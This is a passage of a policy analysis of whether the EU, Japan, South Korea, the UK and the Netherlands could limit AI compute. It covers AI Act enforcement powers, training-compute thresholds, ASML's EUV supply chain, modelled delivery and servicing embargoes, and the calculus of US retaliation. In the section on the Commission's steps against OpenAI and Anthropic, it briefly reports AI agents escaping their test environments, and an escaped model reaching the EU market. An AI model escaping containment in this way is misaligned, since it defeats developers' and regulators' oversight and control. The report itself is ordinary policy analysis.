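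Washington's change of language in 2025 may have done the most damage by making it harder for allies to propose chip controls on safety grounds. While American officials described frontier AI as a danger whoever built it, an ally could at least have proposed limits on compute in Washington's own terms. In 2026 American officials again spoke of dangers in American models, but they kept chips out of their talks with China on AI incidents and continued to justify chip controls by rivalry. An ally would now have to make the case for safety-based controls largely alone. An EU member state would have a legal basis for such controls, because the public-security ground in the dual-use regulation is not limited to military threats or to any particular country. No member state is known to have used it to restrict chips because of the dangers of AI.

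## Whether allied governments want limits on compute

EU governments may have left this legal power unused because they do not want limits on compute. The EU, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom all pay public bodies to test advanced AI, which is good evidence that they take its dangers seriously. But instead of limiting compute, officials worried about a dangerous model could restrict its release or ban some of its uses, and neither step would affect the supply of chips. Their laws and budgets are the best guide to which of these measures they prefer.

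### The EU's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, separately from the products that companies build with them. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission counts loss of control among these risks, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU's law on loss of control is binding, although the EU did not sign the Paris Declaration as a body.

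A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, and promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only while its risks stay within that limit. A company that kept this promise might have to abandon a training run. But each company sets its own limit, and the Commission's AI Office can question its judgement.

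Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, usually in this order:

1. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, under the European Commission's *Article 90*.
2. The Commission can demand documents and information from the provider, as the European Commission's *Article 91* sets out.
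3. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The European Commission's *Article 92* covers this step.
4. It can ask the provider to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers are in the European Commission's *Article 93*.

A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

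The strongest power that any of these four governments has over frontier AI is to make a company withdraw a model, but using it would not reduce anyone's computing power. If the Commission made OpenAI withdraw a model, Europeans would lose access to it, but OpenAI would keep its chips and could use them to serve other customers or train a new model.

### The Commission's first steps against OpenAI and Anthropic

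In late August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, so much of the first round concerned copyright.

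The summer's hacking incidents made safety more prominent. In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. The Commission was also building secure environments to test such models itself. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

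Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls the Commission's questions an investigation, but Virkkunen described information requests as the first step and said investigations were also possible.

The Commission may also have limited authority over these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, with some arguing that it covers only models already on the market, whereas many of the escapes happened during testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face. By then the model may already have done damage. On the official's reading, the Commission could punish the developer of an escaped model but could do little about the training that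 produced it.

Despite these limits, the Commission is willing to penalise large American companies. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different digital law. It also added 38 people to the AI Office, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report. But its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has been asking for more access to American models. At the G7 summit in June, she told leaders and technology executives that it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to use the best ones safely, as The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported. If the Commission won access to a model, it would find it awkward to order that model's withdrawal soon afterwards.

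### Weaker powers in Seoul, Tokyo and London

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the systems trained with the most computation must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Officials can demand documents, inspect a company, and order it to stop or correct a violation. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The act also gives the AI safety institute a legal basis, but the institute does research and testing and cannot impose penalties.

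Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mainly a plan for developing and using the technology. Under the Act, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and offer guidance, but they cannot impose fines. In January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked Elon Musk's company X to stop its Grok model from producing sexualised images of real people. Officials could press the company, but they would have needed another law to penalise it. Japan's AI Safety Institute writes guidance and methods for evaluating models, but developers don't have to use them.

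Britain has no general AI law. When the government founded its institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. The institute tests models, does research and shares what it learns with ministers and other governments. Developers give it access by agreement, sometimes before release. This has probably given British officials a better technical understanding of frontier models than officials in most other countries have, but a developer can refuse access or release a model against the institute's advice.

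| | Test a model | Demand information | Fine a developer | Restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, with or without the developer's agreement | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, on the EU market |
| South Korea | By agreement | Yes | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period | Can order a company to stop or correct a violation |
| Japan | By agreement | Companies must cooperate, without a penalty | No | No |
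| United Kingdom | By agreement | No | No | No |

The table covers AI laws and institutes only. All four governments can also use data-protection or criminal law against particular uses of AI.

### What happens at a compute threshold

The EU and South Korea decide which developers have the strictest duties partly by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. EU officials presume that a model belongs in the most advanced group once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a system must also meet criteria on its technology and possible harm.

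Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run project might achieve 40 per cent of that, so together they would perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ a second. The company would pass the EU threshold after 29 days and the South Korean one after about 290 days. With 100,000 processors, it would pass the EU threshold after three days and the South Korean one after 29 days.

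The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it would. It would then have to test the model and reduce its risks. Neither law requires a developer to stop training at the threshold or limits how many chips it may buy. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the company would have to stop training at 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 processors would reach in less than three days.

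| Computation used for training | Duties in the EU | Duties in South Korea under the compute rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | None |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The same, plus notification, testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | None |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | As for 5 × 10²⁵ | Risk reduction, incident preparation and reports, if the system meets the other criteria |

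Computation is only a rough measure of danger. The Commission can add an unusually capable model to the advanced group even if it is below the threshold, and a company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it does not belong there. South Korean officials said when their act took effect that no Korean model met the criteria, so the rule would initially affect foreign developers, if anyone. Neither the EU nor South Korea has proposed turning its threshold into a cap, though either could do so later, since developers would already be counting their FLOP.

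### Who decides on chip exports

The officials who test AI models have little say over chip exports. The Dutch trade minister licenses ASML's scanners, while the AI Office in Brussels supervises the largest models. In South Korea the industry ministry licenses exports, but the safety institute belongs to a research agency under the science ministry. In Britain the Department for Business and Trade issues the licences, and the institute is part of the science and technology department. Japan comes closest to combining the two tasks, because the economy and trade ministry licenses exports and oversees the agency that houses the safety institute.

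No allied government is known to have granted, refused or changed a chip-export licence because of an institute's finding. Licensing officials ask who will receive a machine and whether an army might benefit, while institutes test how a finished model behaves. To act on a British finding that an American model was dangerous, a Dutch licensing official would have to trace the danger from the model to an Nvidia processor, to the factory in Taiwan that made it, and to a particular lithography scanner there.

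The United States has had more opportunity to connect AI safety with chip controls, because its testing office, CAISI, is in the same department as the export-control bureau. A CAISI evaluation published in September 2025 found DeepSeek's models less capable than American ones and easier for attackers to manipulate. Three months later Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models was a response to their abilities but did not cover chips.

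### Public money for more compute

Von der Leyen says Europe needs at least €500 billion of investment in what she calls technological sovereignty. This would include chip manufacturing, computing capacity and advanced models, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). The EU already has 19 "AI factories", publicly supported supercomputing centres that researchers and start-ups can use. It plans seven much larger "gigafactories" and expects to mobilise about €30 billion for them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

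The Commission has described a gigafactory as a site with around 100,000 advanced AI chips. Even if these chips were only as fast as H100s, a developer using all of them could pass the EU's compute threshold in three days, and the Commission would then supervise the risks of a model it had helped fund.

In June 2026 the Commission proposed two laws to speed up this expansion, a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act. According to IIEA's *EU Review* (2026), the package aims to reduce dependence on American technology and avoid conflict with the United States, but critics doubted it would do either.

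A government could build data centres and still want a limit on the largest training runs. European developers have far fewer chips than OpenAI or Google, so a high enough cap would restrict the leading American companies and leave Mistral free to grow. This would benefit Europe commercially and reduce risk. But no EU government has proposed such a cap, and politicians who want European companies at the frontier would have to accept that it might one day apply to those companies too.

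The EU has also postponed some of its AI rules. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. Governments wanted to spare European businesses some cost and paperwork, which suggests that economic arguments influence EU policy. But the delay is weak evidence of how leaders would treat a catastrophic risk, because the postponed duties concern particular uses of AI and the EU did not delay the rules for the most advanced models.

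### The Dublin discussion of November 2026

EU leaders held their first detailed discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, invited two outside speakers. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, spoke on competitiveness and "sovereignty in AI", and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, spoke on AI's wider effects on society, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Голова Євроради запросив європейських лідерів на неформальний саміт ЄС з питань ШІ*.

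The leaders' preparatory note described Europe as lacking computing power. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reported that the note listed dependence on foreign suppliers for compute, advanced models, semiconductors, cloud services and AI software. The leaders also discussed cybersecurity, children's rights, elections and international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems.

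Hinton warned them that AI might outgrow human control. He puts the chance that it eventually wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Von der Leyen said afterwards that the discussion had turned to controlling new frontier models, and compared this to the pharmaceutical industry, where companies test a product intensively before people can use it. McCurry also reported in *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind* that she said Hinton wanted Europe to start global governance of AI. A rule like the one for medicines would be much stricter than anything in the AI Act, because a company would need to show that its model was safe before releasing it. The rule would not by itself limit the size of the models a company could train.

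The EU leaders made no major decisions and had not planned to. Estonia and Finland wanted a common EU response to serious AI incidents, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said the difficulty was regulating for safety without slowing Europe down in a very intense economic competition, according to Calea Europeană's *Nicușor Dan, după primul summit în care liderii UE au discutat*.

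Others were less interested. Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said on arrival that there were much more important things to discuss, and the conversation soon moved to who should represent the EU in peace talks on Ukraine. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying POLITICO, noted that a Microsoft outage had disrupted EU institutions that Thursday and Friday. Dependence on a foreign supplier is a more immediate AI problem for European officials than a future superintelligence, and they can put money towards solving it.

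### The Tech Creators summit in Paris

The economic side of the Dublin discussion led to action within three weeks. On 2 December President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted the Tech Creators summit at the Élysée. Eight companies took part: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. ASML and Mistral agreed to develop European computing capacity for frontier models, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Other projects included design centres for high-performance chips.

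The heads of the eight companies and six political leaders, from France, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden, Finland and Croatia, signed a joint commitment. They wrote that Europe must not fall behind in AI. They also wanted to keep control over regulating companies in their own jurisdictions and to coordinate trade and export-control policy with their main international partners, according to the text published by the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare. The leaders were probably thinking of the MATCH Act. They presented export controls as something for partners to negotiate, not as a way to slow dangerous AI.

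ASML's part in the summit matters because any Dutch restriction would have to rely on the company's machines. ASML has invested €1.7 billion in Mistral and owns about 11 per cent of it, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). It therefore also profits if a frontier AI developer grows. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called for simpler European rules and warned that otherwise "we will fall behind".

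Macron said the following day that it was very difficult to make progress without TSMC and Nvidia. He wanted long-term contracts with such suppliers and more investment from them in France, according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026). In a post that Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026) reproduced, he said that data-centre projects in France had reserved 25 gigawatts of electricity, compared with 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025. Many of these projects may never open, but since Macron is promoting them, he is unlikely to be planning to restrict the supply of chips.

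Macron also proposed in June that some democracies discuss and cooperate on AI risk, as El Español's *VivaTech y el G7 defienden la voz de Europa sobre la IA* (2026) reported, and he convened the November meeting that produced the Paris Declaration. He seems to regard safety rules and more computing power as compatible. The EU, too, was restricting a harmful use of AI while its leaders promised more chips. Its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on the day of the Tech Creators summit, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

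### Voters and calls to leave the race

Public opinion might push governments further than they want to go, but voters' worry about AI does not explain which governments kept the language of safety. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited. The share was about half in the United States and only 16 per cent in South Korea, where a minister who limited compute would get little credit for it from voters.

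British voters favour strict rules on AI when pollsters describe the danger to them. In a YouGov survey of January 2025, 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before release, and 60 per cent supported outlawing AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban, commissioned the survey. People may also answer differently if a restriction would eliminate jobs or make a service they use more expensive. Neither question was about whether a government should withhold chips, and there seem to be no good surveys on that.

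Some Europeans want to leave the frontier AI race. The Belgian author Jo Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, argues that Europe cannot win and that trying to catch up would make it more dependent on the United States, because it would have to buy American processors. He thinks less powerful models, including some that companies can download and run themselves, are good enough for most work, so Europe should concentrate on using AI well. He was responding to *Europe 2031*, a widely read scenario from June 2026 in which Europe declines because it invests too little in compute.

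Caudron's advice would reduce European demand for the most advanced chips but would not restrict anyone else's supply. Mensch has firmly rejected the advice, and the leaders at the Tech Creators summit rejected it too. It could matter later if the gigafactories fail commercially. A Europe without its own frontier developers would have less to lose from a global limit on training, although ASML would still have sales to protect.

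### Five governments, five different positions

The EU institutions have the strongest powers over models and have started to use them. The institutions might delay or withdraw a model after a serious incident, and Hinton's visit suggests that some leaders would consider compulsory testing before release. In a speech in early December, Costa said that the EU should be a leading player across the whole AI supply chain (The Brussels Times, *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns*). That ambition is hard to combine with a general limit on compute. Leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, and a proposal then to cap training runs would be a real change in policy.

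The Dutch government controls the licences that would matter most. It signed the Paris Declaration, but in early December Jetten promoted European compute and opposed further limits on ASML. There is no sign that his government wants to withhold scanners from anyone because of what an AI model might do.

South Korea is the least likely of the five to want a limit. Semiconductors made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025, and much of the growth came from memory for AI data centres. That October, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 processors to the South Korean government and companies including Samsung, SK and Hyundai. The government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Its safety rules are compatible with that goal because they apply only above a very high threshold and carry small fines.

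Japan's position is similar, though its government talks more about shared work on risk. It has promised more than 10 trillion yen of public support for chips and AI by 2030, some of it for Rapidus, a new company that aims to make leading-edge chips in Hokkaido. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published a joint statement in favour of a "pro-growth regulatory environment" for AI and faster development of trusted chip supplies. Japanese officials would probably contribute to common testing standards long before they considered a cap on compute.

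The British case is harder to judge. Britain has an expert institute, an active group of legislators who fear superintelligence, and voters who seem open to strict rules. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025) suggested that Britain and the EU could form a bloc to manage AI risk. If any of the five governments supported a limit on the largest training runs, Britain might well be the first. But the present government plans to increase publicly owned AI computing power twentyfold by 2030 and offers special zones for data centres. Britain also controls no step of chip manufacturing comparable to Dutch lithography or South Korean memory, so it would have to persuade governments that want to sell more.

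## Whether allies could restrict compute without American consent

None of the five governments plans to limit computing power, but a serious accident with an AI model could quickly change their minds. Whether an ally could then act against Washington's wishes would depend on how quickly American companies could replace the ally's products and how much retaliation it could bear.

### What each ally controls

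The table lists the products that allies could most plausibly withhold. The Japanese and South Korean shares are industry estimates. The replacement times are rough judgements, based on how long chipmakers and their suppliers have taken to develop and qualify comparable products.

| Product | Allied share of supply | Main customers | Time to replace | Dependence on American parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
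| EUV machines (Netherlands) | 100% | TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel, Micron | Probably ten years or more | High: light-source parts from California, other modules from Connecticut |
| EUV servicing (Netherlands) | Nearly all | The same chipmakers | Several years | High: the same parts wear out |
| Optics for EUV machines (Germany) | 100% | ASML | Probably ten years or more | No major dependence known |
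| Photoresists (Japan) | About 90% | Nearly all advanced chipmakers | One to three years | Low |
| Coating and developing machines (Japan) | About 90%, and nearly all for EUV | Nearly all advanced chipmakers | Three to five years | Moderate |
| High-bandwidth memory (South Korea) | About 80% | Nvidia, AMD and other chip designers | Two to four years | High: the factories use American tools |

The German share matters more than most accounts of ASML suggest. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, says that Carl Zeiss SMT is its only supplier of optics and that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines it can build. If Zeiss ended the relationship, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". However, Germany would find it hard to cut off the optics, because EU law generally lets such goods move freely between member states and the cutoff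 would first hurt ASML, a Dutch company.

ASML sells its EUV machines to very few customers. Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, expects TSMC to buy nearly half of the standard models in 2027. A Dutch government that wanted to slow American AI developers would therefore have to direct most of its pressure at factories in Taiwan. Those factories use the same machines to make processors for phones and for Nvidia, so the Dutch government could not easily use export licences for the machines to restrict only AI chips.

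Some of Japan's products run out sooner. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the coating machines that chipmakers connect to EUV scanners. These machines spread photoresist over the wafer before the scanner exposes it, then develop the pattern. A factory can keep using the coating machines it owns, but the factory uses up photoresist every day, and the chemical usually keeps for only several months. Chipmakers also tune their production to a particular resist, so a substitute needs long testing.

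South Korean memory is the closest of these products to the finished AI processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and their American competitor Micron all rely on EUV machines to make the newest generations of HBM, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*. Micron would need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals to take over the Korean companies' sales.

### The light sources made in California

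An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine makes its own light in a vacuum chamber. A generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. A Trumpf laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into plasma, a gas so hot that it gives off EUV light. A curved Zeiss mirror collects the light and sends it towards the wafer.

ASML's San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, developed this source and makes central parts of it, including the droplet generator. ASML bought Cymer in 2013 because weak light sources were delaying its EUV programme. The tin gradually fouls the mirror and the generators wear out, so customers need replacement parts for as long as they run the machine. No other company sells an EUV source that ASML could use, though Japan's Gigaphoton makes competing lasers for older DUV scanners.

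American officials could block shipments of parts from San Diego to ASML, but how well this would work as a punishment depends on what the Dutch had done. If the Netherlands kept selling scanners to China against American orders, ASML could lose its business everywhere without the parts. If it had instead stopped EUV deliveries to slow AI development, withholding the parts would reinforce the Dutch embargo by worsening the shortage for Intel, Micron and TSMC.

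American parts therefore give Washington strong leverage over an ally that refuses a chip control, but little over one that imposes its own. To press an ally to lift its own control, Washington would probably turn to tariffs, access to AI and military protection. It might also order ASML's American subsidiaries to keep repairing machines in the United States, although they would eventually run out of parts from Europe.

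### What happens if ASML stops delivering machines

Suppose the Netherlands stops all EUV deliveries, to every country, on 1 January 2027, but lets ASML keep servicing the machines its customers already have. The calculation below rests on these assumptions:

1. Chipmakers had 300 EUV machines at the end of 2025. ASML's annual reports record roughly that many sales since 2018, including 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to ASML's *Financial performance*.
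2. ASML delivers 65 machines in 2026. Without an embargo, it would deliver 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML (2026) gave a capacity of around 65 for its standard models this year, planned to add 30 per cent for 2027, and was studying another 30 per cent for 2028.
3. A machine starts adding to chip output one year after delivery. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that chips from a new production line take over a year to reach shops.
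4. Every machine produces the same amount, and none retires. This is close to the truth, since about 95 per cent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.
5. Output of advanced chips is proportional to the number of working EUV machines, and customers buy no upgrades.

| End of year | Machines making chips if deliveries continue | Machines making chips if deliveries stop | Shortfall |
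|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, before the embargo | 300 | 300 | None |
| 2027, after one year | 365 | 365 | None |
| 2028, after two years | 450 | 365 | 19% |
| 2029, after three years | 560 | 365 | 35% |

In the first year of the embargo, chip output would still rise by 22 per cent because the 65 machines delivered in 2026 would come into use, but it would then stay level. American developers would lose growth they had expected, but they would keep their existing chips and continue to receive new ones at the 2027 rate.

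The results change with the assumptions, but the general pattern is fairly stable. *ASML’s Installed Base Management Surges on 2025 System Upgrades and EUV Demand*, a stock-market note, puts the number of EUV machines in use at only "more than 200". Starting from 200 raises the three-year shortfall from 35 to 42 per cent. If new machines made chips immediately, the shortfall would be 19 per cent after one year and 46 per cent after three, assuming another 110 deliveries in 2029. New machines are also faster than old ones. If the existing machines average 180 wafers an hour and the new ones would have managed 230, the original three-year figure rises to 41 per cent.

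An effective embargo would have to cover upgrades as well as new machines. In October ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said customers liked upgrades because they quickly added capacity in an existing factory, according to the transcript in *ASML Holding NV* (2026). If upgrades increased the output of all 365 machines by 10 per cent, customers would gain the equivalent of about 37 new ones, over two-fifths of the deliveries planned for 2027.

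AI developers might also avoid most of the shortage by outbidding other customers. If AI chips use 30 per cent of the world's EUV capacity at the end of 2027, or about 110 machines, chipmakers could double AI output without new machines by cutting all other production by about 43 per cent. Phones and computers would become much more expensive, and AI development would slow less than one would expect from the overall figures.

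The timing could still favour an embargo. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in the same October interview that customers expected demand to exceed supply until at least 2028, and that two increases of 30 per cent would not be enough. Buyers therefore have few spare machines. But cutting off new lithography machines would be far too slow to stop a dangerous training run within months.

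### Why stopping servicing acts differently

A servicing ban would reduce the output of existing factories. ASML employs around 10,000 customer-support staff, who install machines, replace worn parts and keep each layer of a chip aligned with the one below. Without these staff and replacement parts, some machines would fail, and others would print more faulty chips.

Nobody has published a reliable failure rate for unserviced EUV machines, so the rates below are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that all 365 machines are working on 1 January 2027 and that a fixed share of those still running fails each month.

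| Share failing each month | Still running after one year | Still running after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 286 | 176 |
| 5% | 197 | 58 |

Output would be 22 to 46 per cent lower after one year, and 69 to 90 per cent lower after three, than with normal servicing and deliveries. Even at the lower failure rate, a servicing ban would do more damage in its first year than a delivery ban would in two.

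Chipmakers could soften the effect of a servicing ban by taking parts from broken machines and concentrating on their most valuable products. They could also do more repairs themselves, which ASML already lists among the risks to its service revenue. The largest chipmakers have excellent engineers and would have strong reason to learn. Over a few years, a ban could therefore make them less dependent on ASML, as critics of the MATCH Act fear would happen in China.

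A servicing ban is also harder to target. If Dutch engineers leave a TSMC factory, production suffers for European phone companies as well as for Nvidia. The Netherlands could reverse the ban by sending the engineers back, but restarting and recalibrating the machines would take time. A ban might therefore be more useful as a threat during negotiations than as a policy carried out for three years.

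### Following, refusing or leading

An ally can follow an American request to restrict China, refuse it, or lead a restriction of its own for safety reasons. A simple model compares what it would gain or lose each year:

- **Follow:** minus the sales it gives up.
- **Refuse:** minus the probability that the United States punishes it, multiplied by the size of the punishment.
- **Lead:** the value it places on reducing AI risk, minus lost sales and expected retaliation.

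As an illustration, suppose that following the United States would cost the Netherlands €6 billion a year. This is roughly ASML's forecast sales for 2026 multiplied by the share of revenue it thought it could lose to a ban on servicing equipment in China. If refusing carries a 20 per cent chance of a punishment worth €40 billion a year, its expected cost is €8 billion a year.

In the model, leading an embargo means a loss of 17 in sales. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* puts ASML's EUV sales at €11.6 billion in 2025, and Dassen expected growth of over 45 per cent in 2026. The model also includes a 60 per cent chance that leading brings retaliation with a loss of 40, for an expected loss of 24, because Washington would probably react more strongly to an embargo on its own companies. In the model, the Dutch government values the reduced risk at 5.

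| Case | Follow | Refuse | Lead | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | −6 | −8 | −36 | Follow |
| Chance of punishment for refusing falls to 10% | −6 | −4 | −36 | Refuse |
| Washington wants all sales to China stopped | −9 | −8 | −36 | Refuse |
| Netherlands values the reduced risk at 40 | −6 | −8 | −1 | Lead |
| Several suppliers act together | −6 | −4 | −10 | Refuse |
| Several suppliers act together and value the reduced risk at 25 | −6 | −4 | 0 | Lead |

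With these numbers, small changes would move the Netherlands from following to refusing. It refuses if the chance of punishment drops below 15 per cent or the American request costs more than €8 billion. This fits the dispute over the MATCH Act, in which Dutch ministers are trying to reduce both the cost of the bill and the chance that Trump would enforce it.

The Netherlands would have to value the reduction in risk much more highly, at over €35 billion a year, before leading alone became better than following. If it treats an AI catastrophe as the loss of ten years of national income, or about €12 trillion, the embargo would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

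That is implausible even if one accepts Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction. Spread evenly over twenty years, that risk would be 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year. A Dutch embargo would have to remove about three-tenths to six-tenths of that annual risk, yet a delivery ban would not reduce chip output at all in the first year. A government could fear AI as much as Hinton does and still decide that acting alone was a bad use of its leverage.

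The threshold would fall if the government counted human extinction as far worse than ten years of lost income, as many people would, or if lost sales did less harm to the Dutch economy than the model assumes. Suppliers, many of them abroad, provide about 80 per cent by value of the materials and parts in ASML's products, so other countries would bear some of the loss. Neither point does much to justify an embargo that hardly reduces the danger.

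### How the United States could retaliate

Washington could choose among several forms of retaliation, and the three allies are vulnerable to different ones.

| Means | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Moderate: the US takes well under a tenth of its goods exports, and the EU negotiates as a bloc | High: the US takes about a fifth of exports, including many cars | High: the US takes nearly a fifth of exports, including many cars |
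| Withheld parts | Very high if it refuses a control; low if it leads an embargo | Moderate: Tokyo Electron and Nikon rely less on any single American part | High: memory factories need American tools and service |
| AI chips and models | High | High | High: companies have large orders with Nvidia |
| Security guarantees | High while Russia threatens Europe | Very high: about 55,000 American troops and no nuclear weapons of its own | Very high: about 28,500 American troops and a nuclear-armed neighbour |

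Tariffs are the easiest form of retaliation for a president to threaten. In January 2026 Trump said he would raise tariffs on South Korean cars and other goods from 15 to 25 per cent because the country's parliament had not approved a trade deal. A South Korean embargo on memory for American data centres would be a far greater provocation. The Netherlands has some protection as an EU member, although Washington could still impose tariffs on products that matter especially to Dutch exporters.

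Withholding AI models would work fastest, as the restriction on Anthropic in June showed. It would also suit a dispute over allies' attempts to limit AI, since American officials could offer to restore access as soon as deliveries resumed. Withholding Nvidia's processors would work more slowly and cost Nvidia revenue. South Korea could respond by withholding the memory used in those processors, which would hurt both sides.

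The most serious threat Washington could make is to withdraw its security guarantees, and this threat is also the hardest to assess. Washington has a reason not to remove its forces from Japan and South Korea over a trade dispute, because they also serve its own strategy against China and North Korea. But neither ally could replace those forces quickly, and even a hint of withdrawal might encourage an attack. The Netherlands is farther from its main threat and has many European allies, but it depends on the United States for intelligence and for F-35 parts and software.

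If allies also embargoed China, it would retaliate too. China restricted exports of rare earth elements in 2025, then suspended the rules for a year under a trade agreement with the United States. ASML had been preparing for such restrictions since early 2024, mainly because its machines contain rare earth magnets. An ally that led an embargo against both countries could lose American parts and Chinese minerals at the same time.

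### What changes when suppliers act together

In the model, joint action halves the chance of punishment for refusing the American request, because Washington would have to confront several governments at once. It also cuts the expected retaliation for leading from 24 to 8 and raises the value of the reduced risk from 5 to 15. The Netherlands then does best by refusing. Leading becomes its best choice only if the reduced risk is worth more than €21 billion a year, compared with €35 billion if it acts alone.

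These changes are guesses, but the order seems right. Governments can jointly refuse to follow American controls without agreeing about AI, as the Europeans who opposed the MATCH Act did. To restrict compute without the United States, they must share a fear of AI and accept large losses. Cooperation among suppliers is therefore more likely to weaken American controls on China than to produce a safety embargo.

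If suppliers did agree on an embargo, however, they could do much more together than separately. If South Korea stopped supplying HBM for American AI processors, production could fall by as much as 80 per cent once stocks ran out, assuming Korean firms make 80 per cent of the supply and every processor needs the same amount. If Micron, the obvious replacement, increased its output by half, production would recover only from 20 to 30 per cent of the original level.

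Micron could eventually expand further if the Netherlands kept selling it EUV machines and Japan kept selling it photoresist. If all three countries joined the embargo, expanding would be very difficult. This is the strongest reply to the claim that allies lack the power to restrict American compute. Withholding memory could create a shortage within months, and withholding lithography machines and chemicals would keep American companies from ending it quickly.

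This plan is unlikely because of the countries that would have to take the largest risks. South Korea would cause most of the early damage, so Washington would have a strong reason to offer it a separate deal. Japan would be in a similar position. A smaller group of European countries would be easier to keep united, but withholding EUV machines and German mirrors would take effect so slowly that the United States would have years to pressure them into giving up.

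### Whether restriction creates new suppliers

Withholding a product gives customers a reason to find another supplier. Japan took this risk in July 2019, when it tightened licensing on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea, including EUV photoresists, during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korean factories kept running, partly because Japan continued to approve many shipments.

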